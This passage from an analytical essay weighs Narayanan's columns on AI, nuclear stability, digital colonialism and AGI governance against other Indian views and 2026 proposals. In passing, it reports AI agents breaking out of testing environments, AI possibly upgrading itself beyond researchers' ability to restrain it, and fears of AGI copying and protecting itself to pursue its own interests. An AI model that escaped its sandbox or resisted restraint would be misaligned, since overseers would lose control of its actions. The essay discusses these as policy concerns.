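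This problem is less dramatic than the "Armageddon of sorts" that Narayanan says businesses and governments face. Ministries and banks can address it by finding out what software they run and gradually retiring the oldest.

### Autonomous weapons and nuclear stability

Narayanan's columns of October 2023 and March 2024 do not discuss autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. His column on warfare of 24 July 2025 came closer to the subject. Civilsdaily's *The reality of the changing dimensions of warfare*, a summary for examination candidates, quotes his view that "digital strategies and autonomous systems" are replacing older ideas of how to win battles, and his prediction that war will become "digitally autonomous and interconnected". Vision IAS's *The reality of the changing dimensions of warfare* (2025), a similar summary, reports his advice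 that India should reconsider its military modernisation plans, which may mean revising tenders for some kinds of weapons.

"Autonomous systems" is a broad term and covers a drone that flies itself but waits for a person to approve the strike. Neither summary includes a view on whether machines should choose targets. Nor does either include a view on strategic stability, a situation in which armed rivals, above all nuclear ones, have little reason to strike first or escalate. The columns of October 2023 and March 2024 do not discuss how AI might affect that stability.

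The Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore (ISAS, 2026) explains in a brief that AI helps India's early-warning systems by processing intelligence and surveillance data faster, but also shortens the time for decisions and brings new risks of escalation. India and Pakistan are neighbours, so a missile from one could reach the other within minutes. If an AI system wrongly reported a launch, officials would have very little time to find the mistake, and a habit of trusting the system would make them less likely to look for it.

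As National Security Adviser, Narayanan chaired the executive council of India's Nuclear Command Authority, which advises the political leaders who would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Few newspaper writers on AI have had such experience, and it is a shame that he did not apply it to this question in October 2023 or March 2024.

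## AGI, power between states and the controls he asks for

Narayanan regards the dangers of present-day AI as "the tip of the iceberg". In his October 2023 column, which the Michael Dukakis Institute reprinted, he calls AGI "far more disruptive and dangerous" than anything people have faced before. He expects it to make decisions that nobody can predict or control, take people's jobs, widen inequality and cause disorder in the streets. He later makes a smaller claim, that AGI could change the world as radically as the Industrial Revolution, which people have already lived through.

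### Unpredictable decisions, jobs and disorder

When a conventional program does something surprising, a programmer can usually trace it to a line of code. A modern AI model's behaviour comes out of a training process that developers set up, and they often can't predict what the model will do in a situation unlike its training.

A system can be unpredictable without being dangerous or uncontrollable, though Narayanan writes "unpredictable and uncontrollable" as if the two always went together. Few people can predict a good chess program's next move, but the program can only move chess pieces, and its owner can switch it off. An unpredictable system becomes dangerous when it acts in the world and people can't stop it or undo what it has done.

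In *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) describe a string of incidents that summer in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of their testing environments. They blame the incidents on unchecked training runs. Narayanan expected this kind of behaviour from AGI, but it appeared in systems that most researchers would not call AGI.

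He also wrote that machines were already producing many of the advances in AI. This was an exaggeration in 2023, but it has held up better than most of the column's claims. Ajay Kumar, a columnist, warns in Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026) that AI could soon upgrade itself too quickly for researchers to follow or restrain. If so, a system could be out of date by the time inspectors finished testing it.

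Narayanan is vaguer about work. He calls lost jobs an early symptom of a "tsunami", but doesn't say which jobs, how many or when. Later writers have given numbers, though not always correctly. Chadha, a retired army colonel, writes in MP-IDSA's *Dealing With the Artificial General Intelligence Brahmastra* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI to wipe out half of all white-collar jobs within five years. Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years.

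Narayanan doesn't explain how lost jobs would widen inequality, but one route is fairly clear. When a firm replaces clerks with software, the money it used to pay them goes to its owners, to customers through lower prices, and to whoever sells the software. If an Indian firm buys the software from an American company, some of that money leaves India. Governments can offset part of the resulting inequality through taxes and welfare.

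His example of disorder is the weakest part of the argument. He says anarchy is already visible in "some of the cities closest to the epicenter of technological innovation". He presumably means San Francisco, whose homelessness and open drug use were often in the news in 2023. Scarce housing and the opioid fentanyl explain most of that. Highly paid technology workers helped push up rents, but they would have done so without AI.

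### The East India Company comparison

Narayanan expects AGI to shift the balance of power between states. He predicts that the "power centers" that own it will be in a few places, and that other countries will send them raw data and buy back the products made from that data. He calls this digital colonialism and says it would have "eerie similarities to the old East India Company syndrome".

A hospital in Chennai, for example, might give a foreign company thousands of chest scans. The company uses them to train a model to detect tuberculosis and sells it to Indian hospitals, including the one that supplied the scans. Most of the profit goes outside India, even though the model could not have been built without Indian data.

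The East India Company was a London trading firm with a royal charter, a monopoly and eventually its own army. It won control of Bengal at the Battle of Plassey in 1757, and from 1765 it collected the province's taxes and spent part of them on Indian goods for export. The comparison illustrates well how a private company can acquire powers that normally belong to states. When Anthropic, a San Francisco company, decided who could use Mythos Preview, its model for finding software flaws, the decision affected the security of Indian banks.

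However, the trade Narayanan describes came later. For most of its history, the Company made money by shipping finished Indian cloth to Europe. India came to export raw cotton and import British cloth in the nineteenth century, after British mills had mechanised and Parliament had ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that the subcontinent's share of world manufacturing fell from about a quarter in 1750 to under 2% in 1900. A Lancashire cotton mill is therefore a closer parallel than the Company. The mill owners' advantage was their machinery, and they could buy cotton from several countries.

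Data is even less of an advantage than cotton was, because people can copy it. India no longer had a bale of cotton once a merchant had shipped it to Manchester, but the Chennai hospital still has its scans. An Indian company could train a model on them too, if the contract allowed. It would be more likely to run short of chips, electricity and experienced engineers than of data.

Nirupama Rao, a former head of India's foreign service, seems to agree. IANS's *India Urged to Build Strategic AI Agency, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) reports that she expects countries to gain power from advanced computing, semiconductor design, data infrastructure, the most capable models and the scientists behind them. She does not list raw data. The news agency also reports that the government's India AI Mission had provided more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips on which developers train models, and planned to add 20,000.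 By comparison, the American company xAI put 100,000 into a single data centre in Memphis in 2024.

These two accounts imply different policies for India. If data is the scarce ingredient, India can gain bargaining power by keeping its data at home. If chips are scarce, a ban on exporting data would mostly annoy foreign companies, and India would do better to build computing capacity instead.

The comparison also leaves out force. The Company ruled through soldiers, and its subjects couldn't vote it out. India's government today can tax foreign AI companies, refuse them contracts or ban their products, as it banned the Chinese video app TikTok in 2020. A ban does more harm when no domestic product is as good, so dependence would still limit what a government dared to do. But it would give foreign firms much less control than an army gave the Company.

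Rao doesn't think India can avoid dependence, because AI relies on supply chains that cross many borders. Even the United States gets most of its best AI chips from factories in Taiwan. She recommends "strategic agency" rather than autonomy, meaning enough ability at home, and enough different partners abroad, that other countries must take India's choices seriously. She suggests France, Germany, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries as partners in research and manufacturing, Singapore for its experience of regulation, and the Gulf states for capital and energy. Officials can act on this more easily than on a warning about colonialism, since they can count India's suppliers and work out how quickly India could replace one.

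The economist Nitin Desai is closer to Narayanan's view. In *Four priorities for India's AI policy* (Business Standard, 2026), he calls for a policy framework that would keep India from becoming dependent on others and preserve some control over AI.

### Oppenheimer and the arms race

Narayanan thinks the world may be close to an "Oppenheimer Moment". J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. A film about him came out three months before the column, and its director, Christopher Nolan, had said that AI researchers were using the same phrase about themselves.

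It is unclear which moment they mean. Before the first test in July 1945, the scientists could in principle have stopped. By late 1949, when Oppenheimer advised against building the hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union had its own atomic bomb, and President Truman soon overruled him. Narayanan probably means the earlier date, because he still discusses halting the work.

The comparison shows how a technology can frighten the people who build it, but it is less useful for working out how to control AI. The US government owned the atomic bomb project and could have closed it without taking away anything that ordinary people used. AI is sold to the public by private companies, and a model that can help a hacker also translates letters and checks tax returns.

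Narayanan also writes of "a new kind of arms race". In an arms race, each side builds because it fears the other will, and both can end up less safe. He doesn't say who is racing, and neither of his two columns on AI analyses the rivalry between the United States and China. Kumar, who does analyse it, argues that neither country is likely to hold back alone because the other might surge ahead. This is a good reason to doubt that one country will stop by itself, but it doesn't rule out an agreement in which both slow down and each can check on the other.

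Nuclear powers have made such agreements. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, capped each side's deployed long-range warheads at 1,550 and provided for inspections. It expired in February 2026. India's Foreign Secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the expiry was a major setback and that preventing an arms race was more vital than ever, according to News On AIR (2026), the news service of India's public radio. He also stressed India's commitment to using military AI responsibly and its national framework for judging whether defence AI is trustworthy.

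A similar treaty on AI would need something inspectors could count. The largest data centres are the best candidates, because they use so much electricity that a country would struggle to hide them. The finished model is much harder to control, because it fits on a few hard drives and a thief can copy it.

### What he asks governments to do

Narayanan's requests in the two columns are short:

- Governments should consider reining in or halting the most advanced AGI work, or forbidding "unfettered experimentation" (October 2023).
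- States and technology companies should work together more closely (October 2023).
- AI needs checks and balances (March 2024).
- India should be cautious towards what he calls an "unproven entity" (March 2024).

He hedges the October requests heavily. He says a halt "may not be easy", though he suggests the alternative could be worse. He describes closer collaboration as "perhaps" necessary and "easier said than done".

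The two October requests may also conflict. The atomic bomb came out of very close collaboration between a state and its scientists and manufacturers. If the United States or China worked more closely with its AI companies to win, the race would speed up. Collaboration would slow it only if the state used its access to inspect and restrain the companies, and Narayanan doesn't say he means this.

In October 2023, Narayanan wrote that AGI could "alter the very fabric of nation-states". By March 2024 he was calmer, and left open whether AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of control over humanity's future. He may simply have been more careful in a column about an election only weeks away. Experts disagree about existential risk, so leaving the question open is reasonable, but it makes his requests hard to judge. "Checks and balances" would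 be too weak if AI had even a few percent chance of killing everyone, while halting the research could sacrifice a great deal for little benefit if the chance were negligible.

The columns also name no institution or treaty, no level of capability that would trigger restrictions, and no way to verify compliance. Narayanan helped negotiate the India-US nuclear agreement, which was far more specific and provided for inspections of civilian reactors.

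Kumar fills some of these gaps. He wants Indian regulations with capability thresholds, so that testing and oversight become stricter as a system becomes more powerful and autonomous. He models them on biosafety levels, which set stricter rules for laboratories that handle more dangerous germs. He thinks the European Union's AI Act depends too much on how people use a system. A customer-service AI might start as a low-risk product, then learn to find an organisation's errors and correct them on its own. Kumar therefore wants regulators to keep assessing what a system can do and to have delegated authority to act quickly, much as aviation authorities do when they discover a new fault. He also wants the India AI Mission to pay for the testing.

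Kumar doesn't say where the thresholds should be, and Indian rules would apply to foreign laboratories only when they wanted to sell in India. Ravindran and Joshi also want independent checks on AI systems and rules that give different users different levels of access.

Chadha proposes an international task force modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and sends evaluators to check whether countries meet them. He thinks India should lead it because it is the most populous country, stands outside the great-power rivalry and can speak for poorer nations.

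The Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes banks elsewhere wary of dealing with them. It cannot punish anyone directly. Pakistan was on its "grey list" from 2018 to 2022, which may be part of the model's appeal to an Indian defence writer. The method would work less well for AI, because an AI task force would most need to restrain the United States and China, and few countries could shun either without hurting themselves.

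Proposals from 2026 are more specific than Narayanan's. In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called for outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next. Al Jazeera reported the same month that UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year. Amodei opposes a general pause, which Narayanan was willing to consider.

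### Other Indian views

D. C. Pathak, like Narayanan, once directed the Intelligence Bureau, but he treats AI as a tool. His article *Artificial intelligence for national security*, apparently from November 2020, divides security work into finding out what an enemy intends and deciding how to respond. He thinks AI helps greatly with the first because it can sift more data than any analyst, but that people must choose the response. Threats come from human beings, he argues, and understanding them takes imagination and a knowledge of human nature, while a bad decision could gravely harm the nation. He accepts that commanders short of time may have to delegate some decisions to machines, but thinks it unlikely that anyone would use autonomous lethal weapons without a person involved. Three years before Narayanan's column, he also expected enemies to use AI to produce more misinformation.

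ANI's *Rajnath Singh Compares AI to Bhasmasur, Warns of Dual-Use Threats* (2026) reports a speech of 30 April in which Defence Minister Rajnath Singh said that an AI model able to find software flaws could strengthen banks, hospitals and the power grid, or destroy them in the wrong hands. He compared such a model to Bhasmasur, a demon in Hindu mythology who received a boon from the god Shiva and then used it to threaten him. Singh still wants the military to use more AI. He said that it had made Indian strikes more precise in Operation Sindoor, the May 2025 attack on targets in Pakistan, and that the armed forces planned to expand its use.

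Chadha fears that AGI will stop being a tool. He expects it to teach, protect and copy itself until it pursues interests of its own. He compares it to the Brahmastra, the most powerful weapon in the Hindu epics, which the warrior Ashwatthama fired in anger and could not recall. Singh's comparison, Bhasmasur, would suit Chadha's fear better, because Bhasmasur turned on the god who gave him his power. The Brahmastra would better suit Singh's fear of a weapon reaching the wrong hands.

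Foreign Minister S. Jaishankar told a meeting in New York in September that autonomous systems at sea make it harder to say who is responsible for an incident, raise the risk of escalation and leave less time for decisions, according to IANS's *EAM Jaishankar calls for harnessing AI potential, mitigating emerging risks* (2026). If an unmanned vessel cut an undersea cable, for instance, the victim might have to respond before it knew who had sent the vessel or whether the damage was intentional. Jaishankar wants states to follow the UN Charter and the law of the sea, and to be more open with one another. He also pointed to a declaration from the recent BRICS summit of large emerging economies, which calls for "democratic access to AI resources", a diplomatic answer to the concentration of power that Narayanan fears.

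In September 2026 India's information technology ministry announced that the country had no need to delay its AI efforts and would use AI to simplify public services. *எச்சரிக்கிறது நுண்ணறிவு!* (2026), an editorial in the Tamil daily Dinamani, replied that the country must handle AI with caution, which is close to Narayanan's advice.

The ministry has a reasonable case for public services. India has no frontier AI of its own, as Kumar points out, and its immediate needs are development and higher productivity. Delaying an Indian pension website would not slow the AI laboratories in California. India could continue such projects and still press the United States and China to accept limits on their most advanced systems.
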